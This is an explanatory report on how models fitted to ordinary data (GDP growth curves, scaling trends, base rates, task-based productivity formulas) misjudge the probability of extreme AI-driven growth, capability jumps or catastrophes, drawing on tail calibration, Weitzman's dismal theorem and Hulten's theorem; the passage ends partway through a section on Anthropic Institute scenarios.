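# Why models calibrated on ordinary conditions mislead about extreme AI outcomes

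## What it means to fit a model to ordinary conditions

Many forecasts about AI come from fitted models, which are equations with parameters estimated from observed data. Economists use decades of growth and employment figures, AI researchers use the test scores of past systems, and risk analysts use records of past accidents. Nearly all of these data describe ordinary conditions, in which growth stayed in its usual range, AI systems improved at a fairly steady rate, and harms remained small or local. Yet people also use these models to judge extreme outcomes, such as a catastrophe or an economy that grows several times faster than usual.

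US economic growth is a simple example. FRED's *National Accounts* series, from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists annual US output growth from 1948 to 2024. Over the last 25 of those years, growth averaged 2.2%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of about 1.8 percentage points. An analyst can build a quick model by fitting a bell curve to those 25 numbers. The curve works decently for ordinary questions. It implies that the economy shrinks in about one year in ten, and the economy shrank in two of the 25.

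*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios, and in the most extreme one growth reaches 15% by 2030. Suppose the analyst uses the same curve to estimate the chance of 15% growth. That rate is about seven standard deviations above the average, and the curve puts its chance at one in several trillion per year. Nobody should believe this number, because it is based on 25 years in which growth never passed 6.2% and on the analyst's decision to use a bell curve, with no information about AI.

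### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Economists calibrate a model by setting its parameters from data or earlier estimates. Korinek and colleagues do this for the labour market in a part of their paper headed "Normal times". In US survey data for 2010–2019, 22% of unemployed people found a job in an average month, and the rate in the model's starting state is almost exactly the same. They also chose the growth rate of the labour force so that GDP grows at 2% a year without AI. These choices make the model resemble the recent US economy, but they don't establish how likely any of the scenarios is, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

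Forecasters use the word "calibrated" differently. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition for quantities such as rainfall, where each forecast is a probability distribution $F$. The value $F(Y)$ is the position of the actual outcome $Y$ in that distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The forecasts are calibrated if these values are spread evenly, with a tenth of outcomes in the bottom tenth of their forecast distributions, half in the bottom half, and so on.

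A forecaster can pass this test even if every forecast is off. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster leans too high half the time and too low the other half, but the biases cancel and the landing points still spread evenly.

The two meanings of "calibrated" are easy to confuse. RAND, an American policy research organisation, says its projections come from a "calibrated endogenous growth model" ("endogenous" means that growth arises from decisions inside the model, such as research spending). RAND uses "calibrated" only in the economists' sense, but a reader could think the model has a record of accurate forecasts. It is clearer to call such a model "fitted" and to keep "well-calibrated" for forecasts whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

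### Regimes, tails and functional forms

A regime is a period in which the same relationships between causes and outcomes hold. Someone who drives to work over a bridge can use the last two hundred trips to predict quite well how long tomorrow's will take. When the bridge closes, the regime changes, and even careful timings of those trips are nearly useless for predicting that day's drive.

US growth exceeded 15% three years in a row in the 1940s, though the country's recent record makes such growth look impossible. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series, which goes back to 1929, implies growth of 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, as war production drew in idle workers and factories. Fitting a bell curve to the 1930–2025 figures in DBnomics' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* gives an average of 3.3% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points.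 On that curve, 15% is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is about one in 160 per year. Growth actually exceeded 15% in three of the 96 years, or one in 32.

None of these figures obviously suits AI, since automation need not resemble either a war economy or the 2010s. But changing only the years used to fit the bell curve changed its estimate by a factor of more than ten billion.

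The tail of a probability distribution covers the rare, extreme outcomes. Adult height has a thin tail, since a few people are 2.10 metres tall but nobody is four metres tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, with some people a thousand times richer than a prosperous doctor. A tail is heavy if it falls off more slowly than an exponential one, so very large events keep a noticeable probability.

Storm damage shows how much the assumed shape of the tail can matter. Suppose one storm in ten costs a town more than $1 million, and one in a hundred costs it more than $2 million. An exponential tail and a power-law tail can both fit these figures exactly. If the tail is exponential, each additional $1 million of damage divides the chance by ten, so a storm costing more than $10 million has a chance of one in ten billion. If the tail follows a power law, each doubling of the damage divides the chance by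 ten, and the same storm has a chance of about one in 21,000.

The exponential, the power law and the straight line are functional forms, the types of equation a modeller chooses from before fitting one to data. A straight line fitted to a child's height between the ages of four and ten, when growth is roughly six centimetres a year, will predict height at eleven well, but it will also predict a height of about 2.6 metres at thirty.

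### Three families of model

Growth models use data on output, employment, capital and research spending to project GDP. The modeller specifies how the economy combines workers and machines, sets the parameters from national accounts and labour surveys, adds assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how quickly, and computes a growth rate for each future year. The main audience is policymakers and their economic advisers, and RAND names both as intended readers of its simulations for 2025–2045. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several published estimates into comparable scenarios for the world economy. The lowest adds 0.12 percentage points a year to a historical growth trend of 2.07%. The highest has the economy growing 30% a year from 2028 onwards.

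For growth, "extreme" means above 10% a year, a conventional threshold that separates unusual years from normal ones. US growth has exceeded it five times since 1930, in 1934 and 1936 during the recovery from the Depression and in three years during World War II. *U.S. Economic Growth* reports decade averages between 1.8% and 4.3% since 1950. Postwar data therefore give a model no examples of extreme growth to fit.

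**Scaling laws and capability trends** extrapolate from measurements of AI systems. A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Developers fit the equation to small training runs and use it to estimate the error of a much larger run before paying for it.

Capability trends track performance over time. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and uses the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure a system's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the system on the same tasks, and finds the task length, in human time, at which the system succeeds half the time. A line through the longest horizons at successive dates gives a doubling time, and extending the line gives a date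 for any horizon.

Researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly post METR's graph, and the press regularly cites it, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The article also says the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR sounds a little more careful. In the title of its latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

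The extreme outcome for this family is a sudden jump in capability, meaning a gain far larger than the trend predicts for the time elapsed, such as several years of progress within a few months. A jump is extreme relative to the fitted line, but a steady exponential will also reach an extreme level of capability if it continues for long enough.

**Base rates** are the simplest method. The analyst takes a list of past incidents, with dates and some grading of severity, and divides the count by a measure of exposure, such as the years elapsed or the number of systems in use. The analyst then uses the resulting frequency as the probability for the future. If a crossroads had thirty crashes in ten years, the analyst would expect about three next year. Insurers price policies this way, and safety regulators use the same method for machinery with a long operating history.

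Estimating a rate from the number of past events works for AI harms that happen often. The extreme outcomes in this report are mass-casualty events and irreversible events, such as a permanent loss of human control. The historical count of these is zero or close to it, depending on how much of a death toll is attributed to the AI involved, so there is almost no data from which to estimate a rate.

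### Errors in both directions

Fitted models can make extremes look too unlikely, as in the growth example, but they can also make them look too likely, particularly when someone extends a rising trend.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. They assumed that a larger human population, being better able to cooperate, grows faster in percentage terms. With $t$ as the calendar year, their fit was

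$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, at which point the population $N$ becomes infinite. This infinity comes from the equation's functional form, and the data determined only its date. Gibbs (2026) revisited the paper in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* when that date arrived. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. But the equation was serious, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. For 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, but the world had fewer than 8 billion because people had chosen to have fewer children, a possibility the equation left out.

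Between 2012 and 2018, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended that trend to show that it could not last. If the price of computation stayed constant, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price every two years would delay this only until May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break well before then, and it did. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, compared with more than elevenfold under the old trend. Over six years, the old rate would lead to about 150 times as much computation as the new one.

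A forecaster who expected the slowdown in computing power to slow progress in abilities would also have been wrong. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that her median forecast for the end of that year was 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run average. Within weeks, a new model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. It had come out two and a half months after the five-hour model, while at the long-run rate that gain should have taken about eight months.

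The measurement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the previous record, and Cotra says she does not take the specific number literally. Even so, she judged her forecast much too conservative less than two months after making it.

Good predictions of ordinary outcomes don't guarantee good predictions of extreme ones. The doomsday equation predicted well for about three decades before it began to fail. Allen and colleagues show that a forecast can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extremes, and they propose checking the tail directly. They test whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts imply. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests building a similar check into training by adding a penalty for errors in the tail.

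Both proposals need records of past extremes. Allen and colleagues test theirs on European rainfall, where heavy downpours are frequent enough to count. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-driven growth booms, sudden capability jumps or AI catastrophes. Tail estimates for these need other support, most plausibly evidence that the causes of ordinary outcomes would also produce extreme ones, in the proportions the chosen equation implies. A long record of accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions supports a tail estimate only to the extent that this evidence is strong.

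## Why a good fit says little about the tail

A bell curve has two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation, and an analyst usually has to estimate both from a sample. Errors in those estimates make little difference for ordinary questions, but they can change the estimated probability of an extreme outcome by a factor of a thousand or more, even when the bell curve is the right shape.

### Uncertain parameters

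Suppose someone has ten observations from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and wants to know the chance that the next one will be at least five sample standard deviations above the sample mean. The quick method treats the sample mean and standard deviation as the true values and gives a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million.

Ten observations are a poor guide to the spread, though. There is about a 9% chance that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5 times the sample figure. At exactly 1.5 times, the outcome is only 3.3 true standard deviations above the mean, and its probability is about 1 in 2,300. The sample figure could also be too high, but correcting for that would barely lower a probability already close to zero. Averaging over the possible values of the true standard deviation therefore gives a probability far above the quick answer.

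The Student-t distribution does this averaging. If $n$ observations have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the next outcome $Y$ follows

$$\frac{Y-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}} \sim t_{n-1}$$

Here $t_{n-1}$ is a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, a number that controls how heavy the tail is. The $1/n$ allows for error in the estimated mean, and using a Student-t instead of a normal allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. In the example, $5/\sqrt{1.1}$ is 4.77, and a draw from a Student-t with nine degrees of freedom exceeds that about 1 time in 2,000.

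| Sample standard deviations above the mean | Chance if the estimates are exact | Chance allowing for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.05% |

The two methods give nearly the same results for typical outcomes. More data narrows the gap in the tail, but slowly. The chance of a five-standard-deviation outcome is about 1 in 63,000 with 30 observations and about 1 in 700,000 with 100, which is still five times as high as the quick answer.

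The same correction applies to the bell curve for the last 25 years of US growth, which put the chance of 15% growth at one in several trillion per year. Allowing for estimation error raises this to about one in seven million. That is a huge revision, and the new figure is still hard to believe, because the calculation keeps the assumptions that growth follows a bell curve and that next year will resemble the last 25. (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg have a formula for adding the chance that such assumptions are wrong.)

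### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied this textbook statistics to the question of how much consumption society should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then, since an extra unit is worth more to poorer people. In the standard model, its value is $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is future consumption relative to today's and $\eta$ measures risk aversion. With $\eta = 2$, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to 1% of today's level.

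If $Y$ is the logarithm of $C$, and $\beta$ is a discount for the passage of time, society should be willing to pay

$$E[M] = \beta\,E\!\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right]$$

When $Y$ has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the expected value of an extra unit is finite. When people have to estimate the standard deviation from data, $Y$ has a Student-t distribution instead. Deep in the bad tail, the probability then shrinks only as a power of the distance, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite.

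Nobody would pay an infinite price, so Weitzman set a floor under consumption, so low that society in effect dies there. He tied the floor to a parameter $\lambda$, which measures how much people would pay to reduce the chance of reaching it. Under the dismal theorem, $E[M]$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ does, for any finite number of observations. In one of his examples $\lambda$ is 1,000, and society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 1-in-200 chance of extinction. With $\lambda = 100$, his rough figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman thought the value for a whole civilisation should be much higher than 100 but had no way to say how much higher.

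The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that people stay risk-averse however poor they become, and that there is no known limit on the damage. It also assumes that growth equals a mean plus a random shock multiplied by an uncertain scale factor, and that people's prior distribution for that factor has an upper tail at least as heavy as a power law.

Weitzman's second, less technical worry was about how economists fit damage. Most climate-economy models multiplied consumption by $1/(1+\gamma T^2)$, where $T$ is warming in degrees Celsius and $\gamma$ is a constant fitted to estimated losses at two or three degrees. He preferred $e^{-\gamma T^2}$. If both curves give a loss of 2.5% at 2.5 degrees, they also nearly agree at 5 degrees, with losses of 9.3% and 9.6%, so estimates for mild warming can't show which is right. At 30 degrees, however, people keep 21% of their consumption under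 the first curve and 3% under the second.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that the assumptions held. He pointed out that under this kind of utility function, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of an impact. He also noted that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect what anyone does, even if they dominate the expected loss.

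Nordhaus's most useful objection is that a heavy tail alone doesn't make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Suppose that at low levels of consumption $c$, the probability density (the height of the probability curve) is proportional to $c^k$, so that a smaller $k$ means a heavier tail. The expected value is then infinite only if risk aversion is at least $k+1$. To estimate $k$, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. He estimated $k$ at 4.2 for the disasters as a whole and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking $k$ as 3, he concluded that the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. But his estimates describe the chance of falling below a given level, and that exponent is one higher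 than the density's, so $k$ should be 2 and the threshold 3.

This evidence counts against an infinite expected loss, but it is weak on the worst cases. The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. After a global catastrophe, the world would have no outside source of trade or aid.

Weitzman later called the infinite result "absurd" and the theorem a "cautionary tale" in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), but he still thought that heavy tails could dominate a finite calculation. Whether they do depends on the limits that the analyst imposes. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reviews several attempts to set such limits. One study found that people should pay 3–5% of consumption to eliminate climate damage, whether warming could reach 20 degrees or 50. Another set a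 minimum level of consumption and found that people should pay 10% of their consumption every year to prevent all warming if the minimum was 0.5% of today's level, but 99% if it was a ten-millionth of today's level.

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for heavy tails in the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. They ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each with randomly drawn parameters and estimated the tail index from the largest results. The index is the power at which the tail falls off, and a distribution with an index below 1 has no finite average. With a time discount of 1% a year, the index was about 9 for Nordhaus's DICE model, 3.5 for PAGE, and 0.6 for FUND, which is low enough for the dismal theorem to hold. Raising FUND's discount to 3% lifted its index to 3.5.

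*Testing the dismal theorem* also examines 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index came out slightly above 1, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. The final version of the paper (2022) calls this "qualified support" for Weitzman. The support is fairly weak, because the tests measure the tails of model output, which partly depend on the modellers' choices. For instance, PAGE draws its parameters from distributions with hard upper limits, which makes a heavy tail unlikely from the start.

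### When people change their behaviour

More data from the same process would eventually correct errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation, but it wouldn't help if the process itself changed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why economic relationships are especially likely to change. They summarise people's decisions, and people decide differently when policy or circumstances change. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

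The classic case is the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In the United States in 1961, unemployment was 6.7% and inflation was 1%. By 1969, unemployment had fallen to 3.5% and inflation had risen to 5.5%. Over those years, it looked as if a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But in 1975, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%, both higher than in 1961.

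A simple model shows how the old pattern could break. Suppose inflation equals whatever people expect, plus one percentage point for each point that unemployment is below 5%. While people expect 2% inflation, the data form a straight line, on which 3% unemployment goes with 4% inflation. A government that trusts the line holds unemployment at 3%. In the first year it gets 4% inflation, as predicted. Workers and firms then expect 4% and build it into wages and prices, so inflation rises to 6% the next year and 8% the year after. The line fitted the old data perfectly because expectations had stayed at 2%.

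Lucas conceded that the problem seldom mattered for short-term forecasts. He objected to using these models to compare policies, which are meant to change what people respond to.

Forecasts about AI can fail in the same way. The number of accidents per AI system depends partly on how closely people supervise the systems, and people may well supervise them less as the systems become more reliable. But a serious accident could also make companies more careful. The Lucas critique is a reason to expect fitted relationships to change, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the change, so anyone who uses it to reject a forecast still needs another way to make one.

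### Events missing from the sample

A sample can also mislead when the process hasn't changed, because a rare event hasn't happened yet. From 1954 to 1976 Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. For years peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, and a statistician looking at the exchange rate in 1975 might have concluded that peso savers were earning the extra interest without risk. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value within weeks. The extra interest had compensated savers for this risk. Economists now use the term "peso problem" for any sample that happens to lack a rare but important event.

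Suppose the peso had a 5% chance each year of losing 40% of its value. Savers would then need about 2% a year in extra interest to break even. But there would also be a 32% chance of seeing no devaluation in 22 years, in which case savers would seem to have overestimated the risk even if they had judged it exactly right.

In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz applied this idea to US shares, which had earned about six percentage points a year more than safe government debt. Ordinary ups and downs in consumption seemed far too small to explain this reward for risk. Rietz showed that a small chance of economic collapse could explain it, because people value money much more when they are poor. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about four times as much after consumption falls by 30%, and 39 times as much after it falls by 60%. Investors would therefore demand a large reward for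 holding shares that lose their value in a collapse, even if a collapse is very unlikely.

An economist who is free to choose the size and probability of an unseen disaster can use it to explain almost anything. Robert Barro answered this objection in 2006 by estimating both from the history of other countries, many of which had suffered economic disasters in the twentieth century, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. Nordhaus cites later figures from Barro and three colleagues for 24 relatively developed countries. Each year, a country had a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster, and the average disaster cut consumption by 30%.

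If the United States faces the same risk, there is a 65% chance that 25 years of data contain no disaster, and about a 27% chance that the 77 years from 1948 to 2024 contain none. The absence of a disaster from postwar US data is therefore poor evidence that the risk is negligible. The same applies to good outcomes, since the postwar data also contain no boom like that of the 1940s.

Barro could add countries to his sample because they had different histories. This works less well for AI. Most countries are getting similar systems at about the same time, so a hundred countries without an AI catastrophe are much closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

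### Calibrated forecasts with unreliable tails

A forecaster's track record isn't enough to judge whether to trust her on extremes, because opposite biases can cancel out in the standard calibration test and still cause large errors in the tail.

A simplified version of the example from Allen and colleagues shows how large the error can be. The temperature in a town is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20 degrees. On half the days, picked at random, a forecaster says it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. On the other days she says between 10 and 30. The temperature therefore always falls in the top half of her lower range or the bottom half of her higher one. Over many days, its position within the range she gives is spread evenly from bottom to top, so she passes the calibration test.

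The temperature goes above 19 degrees on 10% of days. Her forecasts put the chance of this at 5% on half the days and 55% on the rest. The average is 30%, which is three times too high. The temperature goes above 19.9 degrees on 1% of days, and her average forecast for that is 25.5%. The error grows as the event becomes more extreme, and the standard test never detects it.

To catch such errors, Allen and colleagues choose a high threshold $t$ and check two things. The first is how often outcomes exceed it:

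$$\text{occurrence ratio} = \frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the forecast chances of exceeding } t}$$

A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the forecaster underestimates extremes. In the town, the ratio is 0.33 at 19 degrees and 0.04 at 19.9.

They also check severity. For each outcome $y$ above the threshold, they work out where it falls within the part of the forecast distribution $F$ that lies above the threshold:

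$$z = \frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

If the forecasts have the severity right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The town's forecaster fails this check too, because when she forecasts 10 to 30 degrees, temperatures above 19 always fall between 19 and 20, the lowest eleventh of the 19-to-30 range she allows for them. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster could get the number of extreme events right and their size wrong, or the reverse. The last step is to raise the threshold and see whether the results get closer to the ideal.

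A stricter form of calibration does guarantee a reliable tail. It requires that the outcomes follow a particular distribution across all the occasions when a forecaster issues it. The town's forecaster would fail this test, since the temperature never drops below 10 on the days when she says 0 to 20. The test is hard to apply because a forecaster may rarely issue exactly the same distribution twice.

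Allen and colleagues also tried their method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections to the raw forecasts, one built on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution from extreme value theory. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate overall and would have passed the usual reliability checks, but its tail was too thin, so it underestimated heavy rain. The extreme-value version did much better on extremes, although a statistical test still found errors in its predictions of how much rain would fall on days with more than 5 millimetres.

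Someone choosing between the two on overall accuracy would have picked the worse one for floods. For any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution, because extreme events are so rare that they contribute very little to an average. Allen and colleagues show that combining several scoring rules doesn't help.

### The case for fitted models

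These arguments are good reasons to distrust a tiny probability from a fitted model, but they don't establish that the true probability is large. People often claim that old patterns no longer apply, and they are usually wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple extrapolations from past data were generally more accurate.

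A persuasive story should raise the probability of a break with the past, but often by less than people expect. Suppose a real break occurs in 2% of decades, and a persuasive story about one circulates in 90% of those decades and 30% of the others. Hearing such a story then raises the chance of a break from 2% to about 6%. This threefold increase could easily justify some precautions, but a forecast of no break will still be right about 94% of the time. However, the 2% is itself a base rate, and if it comes from a period with no technology like AI, it has the same weakness as any other fitted number.

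Assuming a heavy tail also requires evidence. The Student-t answer of 1 in 2,000 is right for someone who knows only the ten observations and that they came from a bell curve. Suppose those observations are the heights of ten men, with an average of 1.78 metres and a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. A height of 2.13 metres is five standard deviations above the average. At 1 in 2,000, the United States would have about 65,000 men at least that tall, but it has far fewer. Anyone who has seen a few thousand men has enough evidence to reject the heavier tail.

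Even closely related quantities can have different tails. Conte and Kelly compare the intensity of hurricanes with the damage they cause. Records for intensity rise in small steps, which is typical of a thin tail. In 2015, for example, Hurricane Patricia broke the record for low central pressure, the usual measure of intensity, by about 1%. A new record for damage can be far above the old one, because damage depends on what the storm hits as well as on its strength. The best-fitting bell curve implies that only 1% of US hurricanes should cause more than $31.1 billion of damage, but three of the last 71 did.

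Where there are too few extremes to count, the best argument for a heavy tail is a mechanism that would produce one. Climate science has a good example. Without any feedback, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees. Feedbacks such as melting ice, which leaves a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight, increase this to

$$S = \frac{1.2}{1-g}$$

where $g$ is the strength of the feedback. A value of 0.6 gives 3 degrees of warming, 0.8 gives 6 and 0.9 gives 12. Even if the uncertainty about $g$ follows a thin-tailed bell curve, the uncertainty about warming has a heavy upper tail, because small increases in $g$ matter more and more as it approaches 1.

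Weitzman and Nordhaus's dispute over the tail is largely about whether the feedback $g$ could be slightly stronger than ice cores suggest. Weitzman assumed a 1% chance that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 20 degrees of warming. Warming that large requires $g$ to exceed 0.94. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for a maximum of about 12 degrees, which corresponds to a $g$ of 0.9.

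## Growth forecasts built from today's tasks and cost savings

Many forecasts of AI's economic effect start with the tasks people do at work. Economists estimate which of these tasks AI can do and how much money it saves on each, then add up the savings. They usually express the total as a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. When TFP rises by 1%, the same workers and machines produce 1% more.

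### Hulten's theorem

The adding-up relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. It gives the effect on the whole economy when individual producers become more productive:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \, \Delta \ln A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales divided by GDP. US electricity producers have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so if they became 10% more productive, TFP would rise by about 0.4%.

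Nothing else affects the result, including who buys the electricity or what they use it for, because the theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which people have already put every resource to its best use. In such an economy, the gains from rearranging things are negligible as long as the change is small. For example, cheaper power might persuade some factories to replace their gas furnaces with electric ones. The formula leaves out any gain from the switch, but that gain is very small, because a factory that switches after a small price cut was almost indifferent between the two furnaces beforehand.

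### One formula, two very different estimates

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to tasks:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{share of output in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

To get the share of output in affected tasks, he multiplied the share AI could help with by the fraction of those tasks where using it would be profitable. To get the average cost saving, he multiplied the saving on labour by labour's share of costs.

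He took these inputs from existing studies. One estimated that language models could speed up tasks worth about 20% of US GDP. Another looked at computer vision and found that, at current prices, AI would pay for only 23% of the tasks it could do. For the saving on labour, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, in which AI raised the productivity of customer-service workers by 14% and of analysts by 40%. With a labour share of 53.5%, the calculation is

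$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

AI would therefore raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got 6.8%. The comparison below comes from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers choose their own inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
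|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction of those tasks where AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

None of these disagreements is enormous, but they multiply. The top two rows alone account for a factor of 6.5.

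Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found many more jobs exposed to AI than studies of individual tasks had. They raised the 23% because they expected computing to keep getting cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, a rate based on recent experience, AI would pay for itself on about half of the exposed tasks within ten years, or about 80% if costs halve every year. They also used a higher figure from later in the customer service experiment, and added an experiment in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested such a narrow task.

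Aghion and Bunel seem clearly right about costs, since keeping the 23% for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI won't get any cheaper. Their 60% is more doubtful because it is a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. A weakness of both estimates is that they use experiments from 2023 or earlier, so their forecasts of how much AI will help in 2034 depend on how much the systems of 2023 helped.

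The inputs are uncertain enough to produce almost any moderate answer. The gain over ten years is 0.65% if every input is at the bottom of the range that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible, and 12.4% if every input is at the top.

No inputs to the formula could produce an extreme answer, though. Even if AI could help with every task, were always profitable to use, and cut the cost of labour to zero, a labour share of 57% would limit the TFP gain to 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. Anyone who uses the formula in this form has ruled out faster TFP growth before looking at any evidence about AI.

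Other forecasts built from task-level gains are also moderate. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, puts AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 US industries and estimated a contribution of up to 0.9 points. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technologies, estimating that it would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the American computing boom of 1996–2007, and 1.3 points if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

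The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence against extreme growth than it looks. They all depend on gains measured for particular tasks or on the size of past technology booms, so if AI turns out to be a different kind of technology, they will probably all be wrong.

### When the changes are large

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of a change as a straight line whose slope is the producer's share of sales before the change. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out what happens when a change is large enough to alter the shares.

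If half of Walmart's shops closed, people could shop elsewhere, but a country that lost half its electricity would have to shut down much of its industry. Yet according to the theorem, a large fall in productivity would do the same damage in either case, because Walmart and electricity each have sales of around 4% of US GDP.

A better approximation uses the average of the shares before and after the change:

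$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_{\text{before}} + \lambda_{\text{after}}\right)\Delta \ln A$$

When oil became scarce in the 1970s, buyers couldn't easily do without it, so its share of world spending rose. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks cut world output by 0.23% if this rise is ignored and by 0.61% if it is included.

The same effect works in the other direction for improvements. If AI makes contract review almost free, law firms will do more of it, but not enough to keep it at the same share of their costs, so further improvements in it will matter less and less. So if the economy can't easily replace one task with another, the first-order formula overstates large gains and understates large losses. If it can, people shift their spending towards whatever has become cheaper, and the formula understates the gains. Baqaee and Farhi report that industries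 are mostly hard to replace with one another, while firms within an industry are mostly easy to replace. The formula is exact for large changes only if spending shares never change, a special case known as Cobb–Douglas.

This also affects the odds of extreme outcomes. Baqaee and Farhi built a model with many industries and gave each one symmetric, thin-tailed random shocks. Total output still had a heavy tail on the bad side, because a bad shock to an industry like oil and gas did more harm than an equally large good shock did good. Adding up normally distributed shocks with Hulten's theorem would give a thin tail, even if the numbers for every industry were correct.

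### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The model by Korinek and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, extends this approach. It includes investment, research and unemployment, and its authors solve the equations exactly instead of relying on Hulten's approximation. But most of the productivity gain still comes from a product like Acemoglu's:

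$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

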